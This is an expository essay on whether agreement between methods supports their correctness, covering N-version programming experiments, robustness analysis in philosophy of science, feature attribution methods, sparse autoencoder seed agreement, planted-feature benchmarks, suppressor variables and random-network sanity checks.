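$$P(A, B \mid H) = P(A \mid H)\,P(B \mid H), \qquad P(A, B \mid \neg H) = P(A \mid \neg H)\,P(B \mid \neg H).$$

Once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one method erred should not change the chance that the other erred. The methods' answers will still be correlated, because both depend on whether the claim is true. In the example, the second method returns yes 50% of the time overall but 68% of the time when the first returns yes.

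Without an answer key, we can't tell from the rate of agreement whether two methods' errors are independent. Two methods that are each 80% accurate agree on 84% of cases if one copies the other's answer half the time and their errors are otherwise independent. Two methods with fully independent errors also agree on 84% of cases if each is about 91% accurate.

Separate code does not guarantee independent errors either, since some cases may be harder for every method. Suppose two methods never influence each other, but each is right 95% of the time on easy cases and 65% on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Their average accuracy is still 80%. Agreement on yes raises the probability that yes is correct to 0.997 in an easy case but only 0.78 in a hard one. A lender who does not know which kind of case this is should assign a probability of 0.91. People probably want a second opinion most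 in the hard cases.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers measured how independent errors are when people work separately. In N-version programming, several people write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again, now that language models can write them cheaply. Some engineers had also proposed running two versions on many inputs and accepting matching outputs as correct, instead of checking them against an answer key.

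Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption behind both uses. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program.

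The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. They compared 241 results per input with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99.03% of inputs.

If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more fail on the same input is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - p_j).$$

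If the programs failed independently, their measured failure rates would predict about 127 inputs in a million on which more than one program failed. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Distance between the programmers offered little protection. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and every time a particular Irvine program failed too.

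One can also calculate from the published counts how much evidence agreement between two of these programs provided. An average program failed on 702 inputs, and an average pair failed together on 13, compared with the 0.36 expected if failures were independent. Comparing two programs therefore missed about one in 54 failures, which is still useful, but with independent failures it would have missed only about one in 1,900.

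Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not attribute these faults to the specification.

### The dispute over the experiment

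Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment for several years. They called it a small classroom exercise with casual methods and inadequate testing. In their own study at UCLA, six programs in six languages had few identical faults, which they presented as a different result.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study counted identical faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. They also said that the UCLA specification prescribed much of the design, so the six programs differed less than their languages suggested. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later examined 20 programs in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy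 as a strategy for improving reliability* and, according to the reply, also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

The critics were right that student programs of at most about a thousand lines may not represent industrial software, and Knight and Leveson themselves limited their conclusion to this one problem. But the critics offered no measurements showing that programs fail independently.

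Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs produce similar wrong outputs, not merely if they fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson answered that a control system also fails when it produces no usable output. Joseph's objection matters more for explanation tools than it did for aircraft, because a lender comparing two explanations can at least treat a visible conflict as a warning. The dangerous cases are those where both explanations are wrong in the same way, and these may be rarer than shared failures.

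Knight and Leveson could count shared failures only because they had the gold program. In two earlier experiments, researchers assumed that matching outputs were correct, so they could have missed any error common to both versions. Researchers who grade a new attribution method by its agreement with LIME or integrated gradients can miss shared errors in the same way. They don't know how accurate any of the methods is, and more comparisons of the same kind won't tell them. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that even for programs that people can test, experiments cannot justify assuming independent failures at the reliability that life-critical systems need.

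### Robustness in the philosophy of science

Philosophers call a result robust if scientists can reach it by several different means. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended looking for such results because every biological model simplifies, and a single model's result may come from the simplification. He compared models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three models all implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to use a broader range of conditions, although only one of the models included genes explicitly.

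William Wimsatt supported this idea with a calculation in 1981. If each of $n$ methods errs independently with probability $p_0$, all of them err with probability $p_0^n$, which shrinks with every method added. For two methods that are each wrong 20% of the time, this is 0.04. In the lender's example, the probability that an agreed answer is wrong is higher, $0.04/0.68$ or about 0.06, because the methods agree only 68% of the time.

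Levins also distrusted one agreement between two different population models, because it came from an artefact they shared. Both models imply that species which reproduce faster have smaller average populations. In both, the number that sets how fast a population grows also sets how fast it crashes when it is too large, which nobody had intended. Adding a term for predation to one of the models can reverse the result.

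Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised the more basic objection that if every model in a set is false, a consequence they all share may be false too. Agreement guarantees that the consequence is true only if at least one of the models is true, and modellers seldom know that one is. According to Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), Orzack and Sober consider relying on such agreement a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

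Despite this objection, agreement under every plausible simplification still shows that a result follows from the shared assumption, though it does not show that the assumption is true. Likewise, if integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree when both use a baseline of zero, the lender learns that the ranking does not depend on the difference in how the two methods divide interactions. The lender still does not know whether an applicant with zeros in every field is a sensible comparison.

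Repeated evidence sometimes supports a claim more strongly than varied evidence, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*. In their model, an instrument is either fully reliable or gives random answers. Suppose each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one randomly returns yes 20% of the time. Two yes answers from different instruments then raise the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.84, while two from the same instrument raise it to 0.88. The repeated yes is evidence that the instrument is reliable, because random answers would seldom both be yes.

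The exception applies only if an unreliable instrument would give a new random answer each time. Integrated gradients returns the same scores on every run with the same model, input and baseline, so repeating it cannot show whether it is reliable.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that independence is the wrong requirement. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw it in the pollen of one plant and wondered whether the pollen's shape caused it. He then saw it in other pollens, and finally in powdered minerals. The experiments were nearly identical apart from the particles, so a flaw in the shared set-up could have misled Brown every time. They were still good evidence, because the other pollens ruled out the first pollen's shape as the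 cause and the minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter.

On this account, a new method adds support if it would probably have given a different result under some rival explanation that is still plausible. Let $E$ be the earlier results, $H$ the favoured explanation, $H'$ the rival and $C$ all other possibilities, with only one of the three true. If the new result $R$ is nearly certain under $H$ and nearly impossible under $H'$, then

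$$P(H \mid E, R) \approx \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H \mid E) + P(C \mid E)\,P(R \mid C, E)}.$$

Suppose $H$ has a probability of 0.5, the rival 0.3 and all other possibilities 0.2. If those other possibilities predict $R$ as well as $H$ does, eliminating the rival raises the probability of $H$ to $0.5/0.7$, or 0.71. Eliminating a rival with a probability of only 0.01 would raise it to 0.505. How much evidence a second method adds depends on which rival explanation it eliminates and how plausible that rival was.

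In the earlier calculation with the artefact, the probability is 0.60 after the first method returns yes, and a second method with the same artefact raises it only to 0.61. A second method without the artefact, with the same 80% accuracy and independent errors, would raise it to 0.86, and one with 70% accuracy would still raise it to 0.78. Adding a less accurate method with different weaknesses can therefore be more useful than adding a more accurate one that shares the artefact.

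Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, apply the philosophy of robustness to explanation methods. They require methods to have the same explanatory goal before being compared. The methods must then agree about the same model or prediction and give different explanations for clearly different ones. The second condition helps expose artefacts, because methods that give the same answer regardless of the truth will fail it. Each method must also, by itself, explain similar cases similarly and different cases differently.

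These are sensible minimum requirements, though Schuster and Boge acknowledge that nobody yet knows how strongly meeting them predicts a correct explanation. They also describe SHAP, LIME and saliency maps as having, at first sight, different sources of error. That is doubtful for KernelSHAP and LIME, which both fit a linear regression to masked copies of the input.

### What common pairs of methods share

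To apply these ideas, one has to list what two methods have in common and ask which errors could come from it.

| Pair | What they share | What agreement helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | The model's slopes near the input | A slope found only at that exact input | Saturation over a wider area |
| Gradient times input and occlusion | A baseline of zero, the choice of input features | Saturation, effects of unnatural masked inputs | A misleading baseline, interactions that cancel |
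| Two SAE seeds | Data, training objective, architecture | An accident of the starting weights | Distortions that the objective rewards |
| SAE and intervention on the model | The latent's direction, the test texts | A direction that the model does not use | A direction that mixes several concepts |

When two gradient methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, agree, the ranking probably does not come from a sudden local change in slope. But saturation over a wider area would distort both results. The two methods consistently agreed in Krishna and colleagues' tests, so seeing them agree again is only slightly better evidence than a result from one of them.

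Gradient times input, a gradient method, and occlusion, a perturbation method, have different weaknesses. Occlusion runs the model on a changed input, and the model may react strangely to a photograph with a blank patch. Gradient times input avoids this problem because it uses the gradient at the original input, but saturation can make that gradient zero even when occlusion records a large drop in the output. If both methods give an input feature a high score, neither problem is likely to explain it.

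The two methods can also match exactly, as they did for $x_1 x_2 + x_1$. This match gives some information about the model because it is not guaranteed for every ReLU network without added constants, unlike the equivalence between gradient times input and integrated gradients. It still does not justify the baseline or rule out interactions that cancel, as in $(x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3)$.

When two SAEs that differ only in their seed agree on a latent, this rules out only that the latent is an accident of the random starting weights. Such an accident is a real possibility in a TopK SAE, since about a tenth of the features on GPT-2 almost never reappeared with other seeds, so it is worth training SAEs with a second and third seed. Once that explanation is ruled out, further seeds add almost no evidence.

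The more important rival explanation is usually that the training objective produced the latent. In the example of coloured shapes, any number of successful TopK runs with $k = 1$ would agree on combinations such as "blue square", although the network represents colour and shape separately. To test for this kind of error, a researcher can do what Brown did and change the suspected cause, for instance by allowing two active latents. Changing the training text or the type of SAE tests other possible causes. But ReLU and TopK SAEs both reconstruct activations as sparse sums of directions, so they may make the same error about a concept that fills a curved region.

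**An SAE and an intervention on the model.** A researcher can change the activations along a latent's direction and measure whether the model's output changes as expected from the latent's label. The SAE still supplies the direction, but the network determines the result. A direction that the SAE learned only because it improved sparsity, and that the network does not use, should have little specific effect. Chanin and colleagues' test of the "short" latent was therefore stronger evidence than another matching SAE would have been.

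Interventions also have limits. Adding the "blue square" direction would make a network more likely to output both "blue" and "square", which fits the latent's label even though the network processes the two separately. A large enough change in almost any direction may also disrupt a model, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions.

### When disagreement counts against a method

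Agreement is hard to interpret without knowing how errors depend on each other. Disagreement has one consequence that does not require this knowledge. If two methods answer the same yes-or-no question and give different answers, exactly one of them is wrong. Their error rates $e_A$ and $e_B$ must therefore satisfy

$$e_A + e_B \ge d,$$

where $d$ is the share of cases on which they disagree. The two faithfulness tests for chatbot explanations disagreed on 54% of cases for Llama-70B. If both were testing the same property, at least one was wrong in at least 27% of cases.

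The inequality does not identify which method is wrong. If two methods are equally accurate and err independently, a yes from one and a no from the other cancel, and the lender's probability returns to 0.5. If instead the method that says yes is right 90% of the time and the one that says no is right 60% of the time, the probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.86. Using disagreement this way requires some knowledge of each method's accuracy, the same knowledge practitioners lack when methods agree.

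Jacob Stegenga argued in 2009 that philosophers had paid too much attention to agreement, because evidence from different techniques is often discordant. Some results contradict each other, while others are hard to compare. Explanation methods produce both kinds of conflict. Before treating a conflict as an error, a user should run the methods again with the same output to be explained, the same baseline and the same treatment of absent input features. If the conflict disappears, the original question was ambiguous. If it remains, the methods may use different rules for dividing an interaction, as integrated gradients and the Shapley value did for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. A conflict shows that a method is wrong only when the methods estimate the same defined quantity, and a direct calculation may be needed to find out which method is wrong.

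A conflict can also show where a result came from. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, note that it is valuable to find that a result is not robust. Schupbach mentions the mesosome, a bag-shaped structure that biologists saw in bacteria under early electron microscopes. Whether it appeared depended on how they had prepared the sample, so they concluded that the preparation had created it.

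An unstable SAE latent may still represent a feature that the model has, because a run can fail to learn a real feature. If an SAE has only a 10% chance of learning a rare feature that the model has, a new run will lack a latent for it with probability 0.9. If the model doesn't have the feature, that probability is at most 1. The latent's absence from a new run therefore lowers the odds that the feature is real by at most a tenth. An auditor who has found such a latent in one run would learn more by intervening on the model than by checking whether a second run contains it.

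## Tests of agreement where the correct answer is known

GPT-2's features have no equivalent of Knight and Leveson's gold program, but researchers can create a known answer by making the data themselves. They choose a set of true features, generate artificial activations from them, and train several SAEs on those activations. They then compare the SAEs with one another and, separately, with the true features.

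For the second comparison, Song and colleagues use the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC). It is computed like PW-MCC, but with the planted dictionary in place of one of the learned ones. If the two dictionaries differ in size, the unmatched entries of the larger one do not count.

If two runs both recover a true feature well, their latents for that feature must be similar. Suppose a latent in each run has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the same true feature. Each latent is then about 18 degrees from the feature, so the two are at most about 36 degrees apart and their similarity is at least 0.80. Agreement between runs does not imply recovery, however, because two identical latents can be at any angle to the true feature.

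### Dictionaries of the right and wrong size

Song and colleagues tested SAEs on data with 16 planted features in eight dimensions. The SAEs had the right number of latents, and the TopK SAEs used the correct $k$ of 3. TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. For both types, PW-MCC across five seeds followed GT-MCC during training and ended at a similar level. The standard SAEs' score peaked at 0.72 and then declined. A researcher who didn't know the planted features could have used agreement between seeds to choose the better type.

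By a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, because directions in eight dimensions cannot all be far apart. The score of 0.63 is therefore not evidence that the standard SAEs recovered most of the dictionary.

Song and colleagues then changed the number of latents relative to the number of true features, using TopK SAEs with $k = 8$:

| Capacity | True features | Latents | GT-MCC | PW-MCC |
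|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too little | 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With spare capacity, the runs found nearly all the planted features but still differed from one another. Song and colleagues attribute the differences to near-duplicate latents, because many more than 80 latents closely resembled a true feature. If one run uses three latents for a feature and another uses only one, one-to-one matching has to pair two of the three with latents for something else. PW-MCC also averages over all 160 latents, while GT-MCC averages over only the 80 in the best one-to-one matching with the true features. The runs could therefore agree closely about the planted features despite the gap between the two scores (0.95 and 0.77).

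Both scores fell when the SAEs had too little capacity. A similar experiment with 20-dimensional activations gave 0.74 for recovery and 0.62 for agreement. Random dictionaries would score roughly 0.67 and 0.5, so these SAEs had learned something about the planted features, but less than 0.74 suggests.

In that experiment, Song and colleagues also varied how the true features occurred together. They divided the 800 features into equal groups and drew all the features in a data point from a single group. As the number of groups rose from 1 to 100, PW-MCC increased from 0.62 to 0.67, while GT-MCC stayed at about 0.74. The effect is small, but agreement improved without any improvement in recovery.

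### Rare features

Some concepts are far more common in text than others. To imitate this, Song and colleagues gave ten groups of 80 features unequal probabilities, with the $i$-th group occurring in proportion to $1/i$. The SAE again had only 80 latents. The number that it devoted to a group with probability $p_i$ was approximately proportional to

$$p_i^{1.34}.$$

An exponent of 1 would give each group its proportional share of latents, about 27 for the most common group and three for the rarest. With an exponent of 1.34, the formula gives the most common group about 36 and the rarest fewer than two. Common groups therefore had higher GT-MCC, and the SAEs missed most of the rare features.

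In a larger simulation with 400,000 features, latents that fired often were more similar across runs than rare ones. This relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents and became strong with 10,000. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a single SAE can have more latents than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones. If so, disagreement could mean duplicate latents for common concepts and missing features for rare ones.

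Recoverable features differ from the rest in more than frequency. In the planted data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the features confined to a plane were the ones that neither reappeared across runs nor matched the truth.

### Agreement on a wrong dictionary

When Song and colleagues varied capacity, agreement (PW-MCC) was no higher than recovery (GT-MCC), and they describe PW-MCC as a practical lower bound on GT-MCC. The bound does not hold when training rewards every run for the same mistake, as in the "blue square" example, so high agreement does not guarantee high recovery.

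Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied such a reward in *Sparse but Wrong*. An experimenter has to choose L0, the average number of latents active per input, without knowing how many features are really active. The paper proves that if L0 is too low, the dictionary of true features does not minimise the reconstruction error.

A small case shows why. Suppose two features have strength 1 and orthogonal directions $t_1$ and $t_2$. Only the first occurs on 20% of inputs, only the second on 40%, both on 20%, and neither on the rest. An SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the correct dictionary, it loses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.2. Now turn the first latent towards $t_2$ by an angle $\theta$ and let it represent the inputs with both features. The error becomes

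$$0.2 \sin^2\theta + 0.2\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

The first term is the new error on inputs with only the first feature, and the second is the remaining error on inputs with both. The total reaches its minimum of 0.08 at about 32 degrees. No other dictionary has a lower error, so any two runs that reach the minimum learn the same latents. Their PW-MCC is 1 and their GT-MCC is 0.93. One of the two latents is a mixture that corresponds to neither feature.

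Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found this kind of mixing in trained SAEs. In one experiment, five features were each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. The researchers then started an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 at the correct solution, and training moved it away. The fifth feature tended to occur with the other four, and the latents for those four each absorbed part of it. When the fifth feature instead tended to be inactive while the others were active, the latents absorbed a negative amount of it.

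In a test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, lower than the correct dictionary's error of 4.88 at the same L0. The low L0 affected every latent in the trained SAE. An L0 of 18 did less damage and left many latents correct. Raising L0 to the right value late in training did not fully repair an SAE that had started with too low an L0.

In these experiments, training moved SAEs away from the correct dictionary even when they started with it. The experiments do not show whether different seeds arrive at the same wrong dictionary, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not match latents between seeds in their main experiments. They used repeated runs to average a different score, the similarity of latents within one SAE. In the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0, because latents that mix features overlap.

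Song and colleagues also varied $k$, in data with 40 features of which eight were active at a time. GT-MCC was highest at $k = 8$, fell sharply for smaller values, and fell slowly for larger ones. They did not plot PW-MCC, and they describe it inconsistently. In the main text they write that too small a $k$ lowers both scores, but in an appendix they warn that high PW-MCC with poor reconstruction may indicate too small a $k$. If the appendix is right, high agreement could be misleading, because all the runs would be incomplete in the same way. The experiment is also hard for any SAE, because its activations have only eight dimensions and the spark condition requires at least 16 when eight features are active.

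This matters for SAEs on language models because Song and colleagues suggest monitoring PW-MCC to choose $k$, and agreement between seeds was higher at low values of $k$ for the TopK SAEs on both Pythia models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 is around 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Text classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best near that L0. They say public SAEs very commonly have an L0 below 100. The two studies used different models and layers, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's score often identifies a broad range instead of one value. Still, choosing $k$ by agreement alone could lead to a value at which every run mixes features.

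### Larger planted benchmarks

Planted data with a handful of independent features can be criticised as unrealistic. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a much larger test, in which features are correlated, form hierarchies and outnumber the dimensions. The standard version has 16,384 features. In this test, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which have a more flexible encoder than other types, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. They did so by exploiting the small overlaps between feature directions, which occur because there are more features than dimensions.

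*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used the same benchmark to compare four other types. It measured recovery by the average similarity between true features and their nearest latents:

| SAE type | $k$ | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

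TopK with $k = 20$, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explain nearly the same share of the variance, but TopK recovers the features much better. The comparison does not include agreement between seeds. Measuring it would show whether the BatchTopK runs make the same errors. A second seed would reveal the errors only if they differ between runs.

A test of agreement against known features needs to cover more than decoder vectors. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds reference points to SynthSAEBench, including an SAE built from the true features and one with shuffled decoder vectors. Shuffling ruins an SAE because each latent then responds to one concept and adds the direction of another. But PW-MCC and GT-MCC ignore the order of the decoder vectors, so neither score would change.

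### Suppressor variables

Attribution methods can also agree on an answer that misleads their users. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a compact example. Let $s$ be the quantity that a model has to predict and $d$ an unrelated disturbance. The model receives

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

and computes $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, which equals $s$ exactly. The second input feature contains no information about $s$, but subtracting it cleans up the first. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

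Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease might depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model can predict the disease better if it corrects for age, even though age alone doesn't help predict who is ill.

Take $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, so the input is $(3, 2)$ and the output is 1. The methods give these scores, with a baseline of zero where they need one:

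| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients, LIME, KernelSHAP | 3 | −2 |
| Shapley value that respects the correlation | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows assume that $s$ and $d$ are independent standard normal variables. All seven common methods in the first two rows give $x_2$ a substantial score. Accounting for the correlation lowers the score, but not to zero, because $x_2$ still helps once $x_1$ is present.

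Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case. The target is −1 or 1, $x_1$ is the target plus noise, and $x_2$ is noise alone. The two noises have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best possible classifier is linear, and its weights satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

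One of their settings has $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, which makes the ratio −1.01. The suppressor gets slightly more weight than $x_1$, the only informative input feature. Including the suppressor improves the classifier, since these values imply an accuracy of 97% with both input features and 87% with $x_1$ alone. With only $x_2$, the classifier would do no better than chance. With other values, the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of $x_1$, so keeping only the top-ranked input feature does not solve the problem.

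Wilming and colleagues derived what each explanation method returns for this classifier. LIME, integrated gradients, SHAP and partial dependence all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noises were correlated. Haufe and colleagues later listed eleven such methods. Four approaches gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero, including the covariance in the table above and a Shapley value that divides up the model's fit to the target instead of its output. All four use statistics of the training data, but using such statistics is not enough, since the correlation-aware Shapley value also uses them and still gave the suppressor a non-zero score.

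One of the eleven is pixel flipping, a faithfulness test that removes an input feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. Removing $x_2$ makes them worse because it no longer cancels the noise in $x_1$. The test would therefore confirm the attribution methods' answer, because it relies on the same assumption.

The problem also occurs with more than two input features. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defined an input feature as important only if it is statistically related to the target, which makes it possible to generate data with a known answer. Wilming and colleagues report that most of the methods tested on its 64-dimensional problem highlighted suppressors.

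### Right about the model, wrong about the data

One reply is that the methods made no mistake, because the model does use $x_2$. If $x_2$ changes from 2 to 3 while $x_1$ stays at 3, the output of $x_1 - x_2$ falls from 1 to 0, so an explanation that gave $x_2$ zero importance would misdescribe the formula. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to find the input features a model uses, but they question what "using" means here. In the data, $x_2$ never changes alone, because the same disturbance $d$ is part of $x_1$. The subtraction cancels $d$, so the output is always $s$.

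Both observations are correct, and they concern different changes. Editing only the age in a patient's record changes the prediction, but an equally healthy older person, whose blood pressure is also higher, gets the same prediction. The reply therefore supports the attributions as descriptions of the function, but not the conclusions people usually draw from them.

Haufe and colleagues describe a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another input feature. If every explanation method gives the attribute a high score, an auditor who takes this as proof of discrimination could demand a change that makes the model less fair. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor would need to know how the input features relate to each other and to job performance. Explanation methods applied to the model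 alone cannot provide that information, no matter how many are used.

### Consensus and correctness

Suppressors show that consensus can mislead, but not how often it does. A direct test would take many predictions with a planted explanation, measure how much the methods agree on each, and check whether explanations are more accurate when the methods agree more. No one seems to have published such a test. The closest studies measure each method's correctness separately.

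Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, modified datasets so that they knew which input features a model should rely on. They found several deficiencies in saliency maps, attention and rationales (pieces of the input selected as the reason for a prediction). *AttributionLab* (2023) designed artificial image tasks in which the relevant pixels are known, and the methods still produced conflicting maps. If each map is read as a claim about which pixels matter, conflicting maps show that at least one of them is wrong. The result does not show whether high agreement is a reliable sign that the maps are correct.

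*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 sparse autoencoder features and checked the scores by steering, which means pushing a language model's activations along a feature and recording the effect. SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method gave identical scores for a linear model. These scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the strength of the steering effects, but their correlation with the direction of the effects was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's plain weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. Agreement among the three methods was therefore a poor guide to whether a feature would push the output up or down. However, the methods agreed because they are the same calculation in a linear model, and steering tests causal effects rather than comparing the scores with a planted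 answer.

Designers of these tests must also choose which answer to count as correct. Some benchmarks use the gradient of a known function. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) argues that this is unsuitable for methods that divide the output among the inputs. For $x_1 - x_2$ at $(3, 2)$, such a benchmark would count $(1, -1)$ as correct and mark down integrated gradients for giving $(3, -2)$, although those values correctly divide the output, 1, between the two inputs. Several gradient methods tested on such a benchmark could then appear both unanimous and correct because the benchmark uses the gradient as the correct answer.

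### From planted data to real models

Haufe and colleagues note that benchmarks with a known answer can refute a method by counterexample but can only partly validate it, because they cannot cover every realistic situation. The same is true when these benchmarks test agreement. The two mixed features and the suppressor are enough to show that unanimous answers can mislead, but Song and colleagues' high scores in the matched case do not establish that agreement is reliable on GPT-2.

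All the planted dictionaries described here assume that activations are sums of fixed directions. Even SynthSAEBench, which reproduces several known problems of SAEs on language models, makes this assumption. Concepts that fill curved regions, such as the days of the week in Llama, have no single correct latent for GT-MCC to match.

The number of features in a real model is also unknown, so researchers cannot tell which of the planted cases applies to it. The PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia is close to the 0.77 that went with nearly complete recovery when the dictionary was too large. But Song and colleagues expect SAEs on language models to have far fewer latents than the model has features, and agreement and recovery were both lower in the planted runs with too few latents. A score of 0.80 also does not rule out a $k$ that is too low, in which case part of the agreement would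 come from runs learning the same mixtures of features.

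## Tests of agreement on random networks and random dictionaries

A null control measures agreement on a network that has learned nothing from training, unlike a test on planted data, where there is something to recover. A researcher replaces the trained weights with random numbers and repeats the measurement. If two methods or two runs agree as much as they did on the trained network, their agreement comes from the input data or the procedures and is not evidence of what the model learned.

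Gradient times input and integrated gradients fail this control completely on ReLU networks without bias terms, because there the two methods give identical results whatever the weights. Other pairs of methods can fail it partially. Two methods that multiply by the input both assign zero to every black pixel, so for a white digit on a black background they agree about most of the image whatever the network computes.

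### Saliency maps on randomized networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the random-network control for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map displays attribution scores as a picture. The researchers randomized a trained network one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, and compared each new map with the original. Plain gradient maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which passes the gradient backwards but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU, produced maps that barely changed when the later layers were randomized. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

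Sixt, Granz and Landgraf explained such failures in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). Many methods that modify backpropagation multiply the scores by one matrix per layer, and the entries of these matrices are never negative. A long product of such matrices pushes every starting vector towards the same direction. Suppose each layer multiplies the scores by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

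and the explanations of two classes start as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$:

| Layers passed | First class | Second class | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers the two maps are almost identical, so the later layers, where the scores started, barely affect the map. If the upper 1 were negative, the two vectors would stay at right angles through any number of layers. Sixt and colleagues found this convergence in guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not in DeepLIFT. Two of the affected methods could therefore agree on an image even if neither depended on how the network chose its answer.

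Later researchers disputed how much the randomization test can establish. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the choice of task had confounded the original results. If an object stands out from its background, maps from two very different models may both highlight it. Binder, Weber and colleagues raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023). Uninformative, noisy maps pass the test easily, because any change to the model changes them. When only the later layers are randomized, the strongest signals from the intact early layers still tend to contribute most to the output, so even an accurate explanation should keep some of its original shape.

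These objections count against using the test to rank methods, and Hedström and colleagues have proposed versions that reduce the influence of noise. The objections do not weaken the case against guided backpropagation, because the argument about matrix products does not depend on how we measure the similarity of two maps. When a method fails the test for a reason like this, we have strong evidence that it ignores part of the network, but a pass does little to show that a method is right.

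### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The same control is newer for SAEs. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Weights | Vector for each input token |
|---|---|---|
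| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Random, with the original mean and variance | Learned |
| Fully randomized | Random, with the original mean and variance | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Before training | Initial random values | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Noise control | Learned | New random vector at every occurrence |

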